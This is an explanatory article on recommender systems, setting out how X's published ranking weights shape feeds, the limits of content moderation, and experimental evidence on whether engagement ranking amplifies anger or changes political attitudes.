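# Can values be built into recommender systems, or must harm be moderated afterwards?

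## How does a recommender system decide what to show, and where do values enter?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. Recommender systems fill the feeds on Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), pick the next video on YouTube, and choose which items people see first on streaming, news and shopping services. They grew out of the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which looked for patterns across users, such as people who liked one item also liking another.

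The effects of recommender systems on people are disputed. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by authors from universities, platforms and civil society, found mixed evidence on polarization, adolescent well-being and news consumption. To address harm, a platform can build stated values into the ranking, in the hope that harmful patterns will arise less often, or it can let the ranking run and then remove harmful items or pay for the damage.

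Stray and colleagues adopt a definition of a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". It comes from the literature on value-sensitive design, a method begun in the 1990s for considering the values of everyone affected by a technology while it is being designed. Content moderation means finding items that break a rule and removing, labelling or restricting them, usually after someone has posted them. Demotion means ranking an item lower so that fewer people see it, without removing it. An ex post remedy is any measure taken after harm, such as removal, a fine, damages or a court order.

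Design and moderation are two ends of a range. Engineers decide what the ranking should favour before anyone posts, while moderators delete individual posts that thousands of people may already have read. Demotion lies between the two because the platform picks out particular posts, as a moderator does, but acts on them through the ranking, as a designer does.

### From the pool to the feed

A large platform has far more posts than anyone could scroll through, so its software narrows them down in stages. These stages are easy to follow on X, which has published much of its code.

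A recommender system first gathers a pool of items. When somebody opens the "For You" feed on X, one component supplies recent posts from accounts they follow and another searches the rest of the network (X, 2026, May release notes). Facebook's feed also mixes posts from both sources, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*. Deciding how many posts to include from accounts a person doesn't follow is already a choice between values. Including fewer respects people's own selections, while including more favours discovery and gives unknown authors an audience.

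Recommender systems remove ineligible items while choosing what to show. X, for example, removes duplicates, posts the person has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words. Those filters are mostly based on the user's own wishes. Others enforce the platform's rules on spam or gore, and somebody at the company had to decide what counts as gore.

A fast model then picks out candidates. X's model turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and keeps the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. The history consists of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. This stage favours posts similar to those the viewer has engaged with before. A post from outside the viewer's network that fails to match is never scored, so no later setting can get it shown. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*,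 a walk-through of X's code, puts the number of candidates per request at a few thousand, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 are shown.

For each candidate, a larger model estimates how likely the person is to take each of a list of actions, such as liking, replying to or sharing it, muting its author, or reporting it. X's model makes about sixty such predictions. Some platforms also predict how people would answer a survey question about a post (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023, *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*). Values enter here through the choice of what to predict and the choice of training data. An outcome that nobody predicts cannot affect the ranking, and a model trained on what people did will learn their impulses along with their considered preferences.

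The software then combines the predictions into a ranking score, the number by which it orders the feed. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The weights reflect how much the platform values each action relative to the others, and they are the most explicit value judgement in the process. After computing the sum, the platform makes adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.

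Values also enter outside the pipeline, through the choice of metrics for testing changes. Engineers test a proposed change by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the main metrics in these tests are daily and monthly active users and sessions per day. A platform can therefore add a term for civic values to its formula, then drop it a month later because people opened the app less often.

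### Three posts and two weights

An invented example shows how much the weights can affect what a feed shows. Suppose a feed has three candidates: a friend's personal news (A), an angry political post (B) and an informative article (C). The platform counts only likes and replies, and a like has a weight of 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 15 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
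|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friend's news | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| B: angry political post | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| C: informative article | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.135 | 0.065 |

B leads A by a wide margin when the reply weight is 15, but A leads when it is 1, even though the posts, the person and the predictions are the same. B overtakes A when a reply counts for more than about 1.7 likes.

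A platform can promote anger without anyone there wanting to. Its designers may have wanted to encourage conversation and used predicted replies as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they cared about, but the proxy counts a furious reply the same as a kind one. Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" score, a weighted combination of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, is a similar proxy.

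The article, C, is less likely than A to get a like and less likely to get a reply, so it cannot come first under any pair of positive weights. A platform that wanted people to be well informed could not achieve that by adjusting these two weights alone. It would need to predict something else about the post, such as whether the reader will learn anything from it.

### The ranking code that X has published

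Twitter first released its ranking code in March 2023. Its weights, taken at face value, made a reply count as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an analysis from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Those weights did not last long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the company had already updated the file containing them once, and that platforms change such weights often.

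In January 2026 X published a new system built around a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers were unimpressed because they learned little from the release about how X works in practice. By May X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Features are inputs to the model. Human preferences can still enter the ranking through the weights, which apply to the model's outputs, and the same notes from X give the weighted sum as the final step.

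X published the working values of those weights on 13 August 2026, and they are plain constants in a configuration file. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (in English, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
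| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open an external link | 0.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will like or report the post, not the number of people who have already done so. Soon after the release, some people wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, and X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to explain the error. The weight for reports is large because the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so with a small weight it would have almost no influence.

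Using only the predictions for likes and replies, X's formula scores the three invented posts at 0.10 for A, 0.225 for B and 0.055 for C, so B, the angry post, again ranks first. If the model also predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report B, the formula subtracts 0.234, which is more than B's entire score. X's weights can therefore lower the ranking of offensive posts, but only for viewers who the model predicts might object.

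X had this problem itself. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that draw people in by making them angry, and that the company knew it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that his remedy was to boost the reply prediction for friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost", but the code that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it 20, rather than multiplying it by 15. It also applies only to original posts between people who follow each other. In the example, this raises the friend's news from 0.10 to 0.25, just above the angry post, whose score stays the same. Bier said that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That figure is his own claim, but the arithmetic shows how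 such an effect could occur without X removing or demoting any posts.

X applies several more preferences after computing the sum. It multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the account. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third about 44%, and later ones progressively less, down to a floor of 25%. One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can rise to around fifteenth place. A final step trades some score for variety, so that neighbouring posts are less alike. Familiarity, a spread of voices and a chance for newcomers are values in the sense defined above, and engineers can adjust the weight of each by editing a number.

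Moderation also happens inside the recommender system. After ranking posts, X applies a separate set of safety rules, which let a post through, put it behind a warning or drop it. A post faces 26 more checks if the viewer does not follow its author. A post that X's software labels as possible spam may thus stay visible to the author's followers but disappear from everybody else's recommendations. This restriction falls between demotion and deletion in severity, and authors often notice it only as a sudden loss of new readers. With the August release, X began to let some users check their accounts for such restrictions (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*).

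Published weights are not enough to show what a feed favours, because they multiply probabilities that come from a trained model. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann says that the code of earlier versions showed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, but that a preference would be much harder to see in the trained model of the transformer-based version. The predictions are also changing. In October 2026 Musk announced models that better predict how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), X has not explained how much weight these predictions will have relative to the existing signals.

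### Why "no values" is not an available setting

A platform can't avoid these judgements by giving every action the same weight. People like posts far more often than they reply to them or report them, so equal weights produce a feed ranked almost entirely by likes. In X's case, equal weights would also make reports count for practically nothing, so the platform would be taking a strong position on whose objections matter, even if unintentionally.

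Stray and colleagues argue more generally that engineers have to give the software an objective, and that a list of things to avoid is not one. A rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories a news service should put first. Someone who says that social media should stop optimizing for engagement still has to say what it should optimize for. Bernstein and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at existing feeds, which they say mostly serve the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Those are respectable values, and a platform that measures success by return visits has chosen them even if it never wrote them down.

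The most popular candidate for a neutral feed is the chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It uses no predictions or weights, and people can easily understand and check it. But it favours accounts that post often, and those that post when the reader happens to be awake. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, of which 99 post once a day and one posts 50 times. The busy account takes up a third of the feed (50 posts out of 149), and a friend's single morning post is far down the page by evening. X's ranking would cut the busy account's fourth post to about a third of its score, but a chronological feed has no such limit. Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow appear only if a followed account reposts them.

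A person may reasonably prefer a feed ranked by time because it is predictable and doesn't depend on a company's guesses about what they want to see. But these reasons have to be weighed against others, such as not missing a friend's news.

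## What can content moderation prevent, and what does it leave?

Whatever a platform's ranking favours, some people will post things that break the law or the platform's rules. Moderators can judge such a post in its context, which a ranking formula can't easily do. But they usually act late, and some harms don't come from a post that they could remove.

### From rule to appeal

A platform finds posts that break its written rules through user reports and classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. Classifiers are better suited to detecting nudity than bullying. Nudity is visible in the picture, but the cruelty of a remark between schoolmates may depend on something only they know. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* cites the personal nature of bullying as the reason the company also relies on people to report it.

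The software may act on clear cases itself and send doubtful ones to a human reviewer. The platform can then delete the post, put it behind a warning, demote it, block it in one country or suspend the account. The author can usually appeal, and the platform restores the post if it finds a mistake. Meta is now handing more of these decisions to AI, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

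Content moderation suits illegal material well. A platform has to delete an image of child abuse, not just rank it lower in a feed. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). More than 2 million of those reports concerned abuse photos and videos.

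Moderation also produces a decision that people can contest. Users can ask why a post was removed, but they rarely find out that a post got a low ranking score, and they have nothing to appeal. Meta has made its notices more specific when it removes a post after a formal government report, on the advice of the Oversight Board that reviews its moderation decisions.

### Delay

Posts spread quickly, so removing one prevents less harm with each hour that passes. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites estimates of a post's half-life, the time it takes to draw half of its direct reactions. The half-life was 24 minutes on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. Removal after a day therefore comes long after most of the reactions to a tweet, but before most of the reactions to a YouTube video.

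Late removal can still help, because harmful posts inspire others. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, each harmful post directly triggers n more on average, and each of those triggers n more. As long as n is below 1, the chain comes to 1/(1 − n) posts, counting the first. If the platform deletes every harmful post after a fixed delay, n falls to some smaller number m, and so:

share of harm prevented = (n − m) / (1 − m)

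Suppose moderators remove posts so late that they prevent only a fifth of the further posts each would directly trigger. If a post would otherwise trigger an average of 0.75 others (n), late removal lowers that to 0.6 (m), and the average chain shrinks from 4 posts to 2.5, a cut of 37.5%. If n is 0.4, preventing the same fraction shortens the chain by only 12%. Late removal therefore reduces the spread of highly contagious material the most.

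Schneider and Rizoiu fitted their model to tweets from late 2022. They estimated that removing harmful tweets within 24 hours would prevent 29% of the harm in a typical discussion under the hashtag #climatescam, and 13% under #americafirst. Both figures are optimistic because they depend on the platform also finding every harmful follow-up.

*Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) found a similar range on Facebook. The study tracked posts by news providers and used a model to predict how much engagement each would eventually get. Removals prevented only 24–30% of the predicted engagement. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025), the study covered 2.6 million posts from the summer of 2023, and a post took a median of three hours to collect half of its engagement.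 Most of the removed posts were spam, so the result may not hold for threats or hate speech. Slower removal prevented much less in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. One policy change took nearly a week to implement, and removing the 995 posts it affected prevented less than 1% of their engagement.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, examined a European Union database in which platforms record their moderation decisions. For content that platforms labelled illegal in 2024, they estimated average takedown delays of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. The YouTube figure mostly reflects copyright cases; the platform's delay for hate speech was 12 days. In their simulation,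 removal within nine hours on average cut exposure by at least 95%, and removal within a day cut it by about 60%. The 60% figure may be too high for a modern feed, because the simulated posts spread only from accounts to their followers and are never recommended to strangers.

A legal deadline for removing posts would shorten only part of the delay. Schneider and Rizoiu took the EU's Digital Services Act to require removal within 24 hours, but Truong and colleagues point out that it requires only that platforms act "expeditiously", and that platforms already report a median response time of under a day after being notified. Much of the delay must therefore come before anyone notices the post, when a deadline that runs from notification has not yet started. Truong and colleagues suggest demoting doubtful posts until a reviewer has decided.

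### Error

Faster removal means relying more on classifiers, which make many mistakes when the thing they look for is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a billion posts are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch 950,000 harmful posts and wrongly flag about 10 million harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts (1 million) | 950,000 | 50,000 |
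| Harmless posts (999 million) | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless posts, but harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so fewer than 9% of its flags are correct. If the platform deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would remove more than ten harmless posts for each harmful one. To make half the flags correct, the platform would have to reduce the error rate on harmless posts to about 0.1%.

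People could check the flags instead. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates that a moderator handles 600 to 800 cases a day and that Facebook had about 15,000 moderators. At 700 cases a day, one moderator would need about 15,600 working days to check the 10.94 million flags. If a billion posts were one day's output, checking the flags would occupy about as many moderators as Facebook had.

Real data show the same difficulty. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Every classifier the researchers tested either missed much of the hate or flagged large numbers of other tweets, many of them rude but not hateful. GPT-5.1, which newer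 language models have since overtaken, caught most of the hate but also flagged far too many other tweets.

The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at deciding which were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a platform could use the scores to choose what moderators review first. It could also use them as one weight in a ranking, without removing anything. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue that used the scores and also prioritized tweets already drawing engagement. With the number of moderators the company reported, the simulated queue prevented about a quarter of exposure to hate. For English, preventing 80% of exposure would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

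Twitter fell well short of that. Five months after the tweets appeared, 80% of the hateful ones were still online, and hateful tweets had disappeared only slightly more often than other tweets. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that so much hate stayed up because of how the company allocated its resources, not because of the limits of the technology. However, their cost estimate assumes that tweets are reviewed soon after posting, which the evidence on delay suggests is uncommon.

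### What changed after Meta cut back in January 2025

A platform can make fewer wrongful removals by requiring more certainty before it acts, but it will then miss more violations. Meta made this change in January 2025, when it raised the confidence its automated systems needed before removing a post. It kept searching proactively for illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for the rest. Around the same time, it began replacing fact-checkers in the US with Community Notes, which users write and rate.

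Meta's wrongful removals fell. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By August 2025, mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). In mid-2026, about 91% of enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram worldwide were correct, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

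Those percentages cover only the posts that Meta acted on, so Meta can improve them by acting less. To estimate what it misses, Meta samples what people view and reports the share that breaks its rules, which it calls prevalence. Prevalence stayed roughly level for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception is violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose from 0.06–0.07% of views before the change to about 0.09% in early 2025 and 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events and part of the first rise to its effort to reduce mistakes. It has started using AI to measure prevalence, so earlier and later figures may not be fully comparable.

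In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, reported a much sharper deterioration. It compared Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. The counts below come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The rates are calculated from those counts and the total number of comments, which grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million.

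| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The politicians received four times as many threats, and the cause may matter little to them. But a given comment was only about two-thirds more likely to be a threat, and no more likely to be harassment, so much of the increase came from the greater volume of comments. Meta had also stopped limiting political content in people's feeds and begun recommending it, so its ranking changed along with its moderation. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these changes, or rule out the effect of a new president taking office. CCDH's software was also wrong about a fifth of the time. Meta questioned the conclusions and said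 its own data showed that hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

### The toll on reviewers

Human review exposes moderators to material that the platform wants to keep from its users. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing content every day scored over 4 points worse on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. A single survey can't prove that the work caused the distress, but the link with daily exposure makes this more plausible. But half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their well-being was better.

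Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. They followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who were offered resilience training during working hours. Symptoms of trauma from exposure to others' suffering did not rise significantly over about a year. However, the researchers work for TaskUs and had no comparison group. Only 131 moderators supplied data at the last stage, and the average would look stable if the most distressed had left.

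AI could spare people some of this work. In Meta's early tests, its newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

### When a few people see most of it

Despite its delays and errors, moderation may do more good than redesign when a small group of users accounts for most of the exposure to harmful content. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of who sees false and extremist content. Around the 2016 US election, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites. On YouTube in late 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. Many of these viewers subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to an extremist channel's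 video.

If that pattern is general, reordering everyone's feed would mostly change the feeds of people who saw almost none of this material. It would do little about viewers who go looking for the material, while removing a channel would affect them directly. Budak and colleagues don't recommend removal, but they want platforms held accountable for what the heaviest consumers see.

Engagement is also concentrated in a few posts, which helps reviewers. Edelson and colleagues found that the top 1% of English-language posts in their Facebook data drew 58% of the engagement. That 1% is roughly 400 posts a day, fewer than one moderator usually reviews, but the platform would have to predict which posts these were before they drew that engagement.

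Determined viewers can get around targeted removal by going elsewhere. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the Capitol attack, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, according to research that Budak and colleagues cite. Filtering may not change behaviour on the same site either. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports no change in user behaviour in two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods.

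### Harms that no single item carries

Budak and colleagues set aside other possible harms, such as how comparing oneself with others affects well-being. These are harder to moderate because the harm may come from a sequence of items rather than any single item.

Moderation can remove videos that break a rule, but it leaves the harm that may come from seeing many acceptable videos on the same subject. If a teenager watches a dieting video to the end, the model may predict that she will watch others, and soon 40 of every 100 videos in her feed could be about losing weight. These might be recipes, exercise routines and before-and-after pictures, and a moderator would be right to leave almost any of them up. If one breaks a rule against promoting eating disorders, removing it leaves the other 39. A rule strict enough to catch those would also remove recipes that adults want. Sad videos are similar,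 because one may comfort a viewer but a whole evening of them may weigh on her.

Moderation can do even less about compulsive use. A man who watches football clips until three in the morning loses a night's sleep, but none of the clips is harmful by itself. A news feed can also mislead readers without containing any false stories. If nearly every local item is about a burglary, readers may come to think their town is more dangerous than it is.

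A moderator who sees one post at a time can't correct any of these patterns, but ranking software has a person's recent history and can change the mix of posts they see. A platform could lower the score of a fifth dieting video in a row, as X does with repeated posts by one author, without deciding that anything was wrong with the video.

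## Does ranking for engagement cause harm by itself?

Changing the mix of posts in a feed prevents harm only if the ranking was causing it. If a teenager's feed is full of dieting videos, the ranking software may have steered her towards them, or she may have followed 20 dieting accounts herself, in which case a chronological feed would be full of them too.

Several experiments have tried to separate the effects of ranking from those of people's own choices. There is good evidence that ranking for engagement shows people more anger and hostility than they would see in a chronological feed. The evidence that it changes people or leaves them worse off is weaker and varies by platform and outcome.

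### When behaviour is a poor guide to what people want

The usual defence of engagement ranking is that people's behaviour shows what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question it in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all of them may hope the host won't refill the bowl. A well-meaning host who takes the empty bowl as a request for more would then make things worse. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

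Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and it counts only the considered self's benefit. The user goes through a feed one item at a time:

- While the considered self still wants to be there, each item is worth v to it on average. After each item it wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it is done, and later items are worth nothing.
- Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing elsewhere.
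- Each item tempts the impulsive self with probability p. The user then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

The considered self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it is done, the user leaves after the first item that fails to tempt the impulsive self, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. Therefore:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

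Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, so that each wanted item brings a net gain of 0.5 and each unwanted item brings a net loss of 1. The table compares four invented feeds.

| Feed | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Most tempting | 0.90 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |
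| More interesting | 0.95 | 0.5 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 9 |

If a platform replaced the original feed with the more tempting one, sessions would become 27% longer while the benefit to users fell by three-quarters. Switching to the more interesting feed would also lengthen sessions, but it would more than double the benefit. Engineers who measured only session length would count both changes as improvements.

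The model also explains why heavy users sometimes quit suddenly. With these numbers, the net benefit reaches zero when p is 5/6 and the average session is 15 items. Beyond that point, a user who foresees the loss stops opening the app. The platform would see sessions get steadily longer until the user quit.

The platform in this model only wants to make its users happy, so the damage doesn't depend on greed. But the model can't show whether a real feed is more like chips or salad. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers some evidence of a gap between what people engage with and what they want. The young adults in the study clearly distinguished between the news that tends to draw engagement and the news they thought an ideal feed should put first.

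### What engagement ranking amplifies

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of preference comes from Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, and some took part more than once, giving 1,730 responses in total.

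The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects whom each person chose to follow. If the engagement feed contains angrier tweets, that choice alone can't explain the difference. The percentages below are for tweets that participants considered political and come from an earlier version of the paper.

| Share of political tweets | Chronological feed | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|
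| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| From the reader's own political side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |

The ranking showed readers angrier and more hostile political tweets, but it didn't limit them to their own side. The share of tweets from the other side rose more than the share from their own.

Participants also rated how each tweet made them feel about the other side, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". Tweets from the engagement feed made them feel worse, but only by about 0.04 points on average. The average is small partly because it counts the many non-political tweets as having no effect.

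Users rated the engagement feed as a whole slightly higher than the chronological one, but they rated its political tweets lower. On a scale from −1 (not wanting to see such tweets) to 1 (wanting to), political tweets averaged 0.47 in the engagement feed and 0.52 in the chronological one. Most users still wanted to see political tweets like those in the engagement feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform.

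Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets, about 20 per person, by how much each person said they wanted to see them. The tweets in its top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore make their feeds more comfortable but no fairer.

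The researchers avoided much of this problem with a small change: when several tweets had the same rating, they put those without hostility first. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Both simulations had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might find more civil tweets from the other side.

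Replies may explain part of the gap between what people value and what their feeds show them. Ziv Epstein, then at Stanford, and colleagues surveyed 715 American X users about their values in autumn 2024 and compared the answers with their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a person's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. According to 404 Media, the mismatch appeared in replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) is therefore too broad when it says that people engage more with content they disagree with. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch, but Bier's admission that X's reply predictor had promoted ragebait makes it more likely that they did.

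An experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, gives stronger evidence of causation. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But the engagement feed didn't significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

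### Toxic posts and time spent

A platform has little commercial reason to suppress hostile posts if they keep people scrolling. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that tested whether they do. The researchers asked 742 users to install a browser extension, according to *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025), an account by one of them. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic content from a random selection of these users.

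The people who saw less toxic content spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. A ranking that learns from time spent would therefore tend to favour toxic posts. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxicity makes people curious, and that what engages people isn't necessarily good for them. This resembles the potato chips in Kleinberg's model, where the user takes another item without being better off.

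People who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. If this effect is general, a ranking that promotes hostile posts does some of its harm by making the people who see them more hostile. But neither the Bluesky experiment nor the Nextdoor trials found this change in behaviour, so the effect may depend on the platform or on how much content the experiment hides.

### From more anger to harm

More anger in a feed is not necessarily harmful. A post about a factory poisoning a river may be angry and still benefit its readers. To show that a ranking does harm, researchers have to show that it changes what people see, that this changes the people in some way, and that the change is bad for them or for others. The Twitter comparison provides strong evidence for the first step, but its evidence for the second covers only effects at the moment of reading.

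Experiments that switch people from one feed to another can test the second step over weeks or months. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Over periods of up to three months, the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other.

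*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment that changed the sources in people's feeds rather than the order of posts. The experiment cut content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 users. They saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

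*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the 2020 election to limit false claims about voter fraud. For part of its run, the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a default feed that suppressed misinformation more than usual. This matters most for the finding on untrustworthy content. It is less clear that it could explain the lack of any effect on polarization.

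### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiment could only show what happens when people stop using an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

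Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine

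Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A shortage of participants probably doesn't explain this, since that part of the experiment had about three times as many people and the estimated effects were close to zero. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed affective polarization, party identification or well-being.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, whose share of the feed fell from 27% to 11%. People new to the algorithm started following conservative activists, and their chronological feeds then contained more conservative posts too. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still follow those accounts and see their posts.

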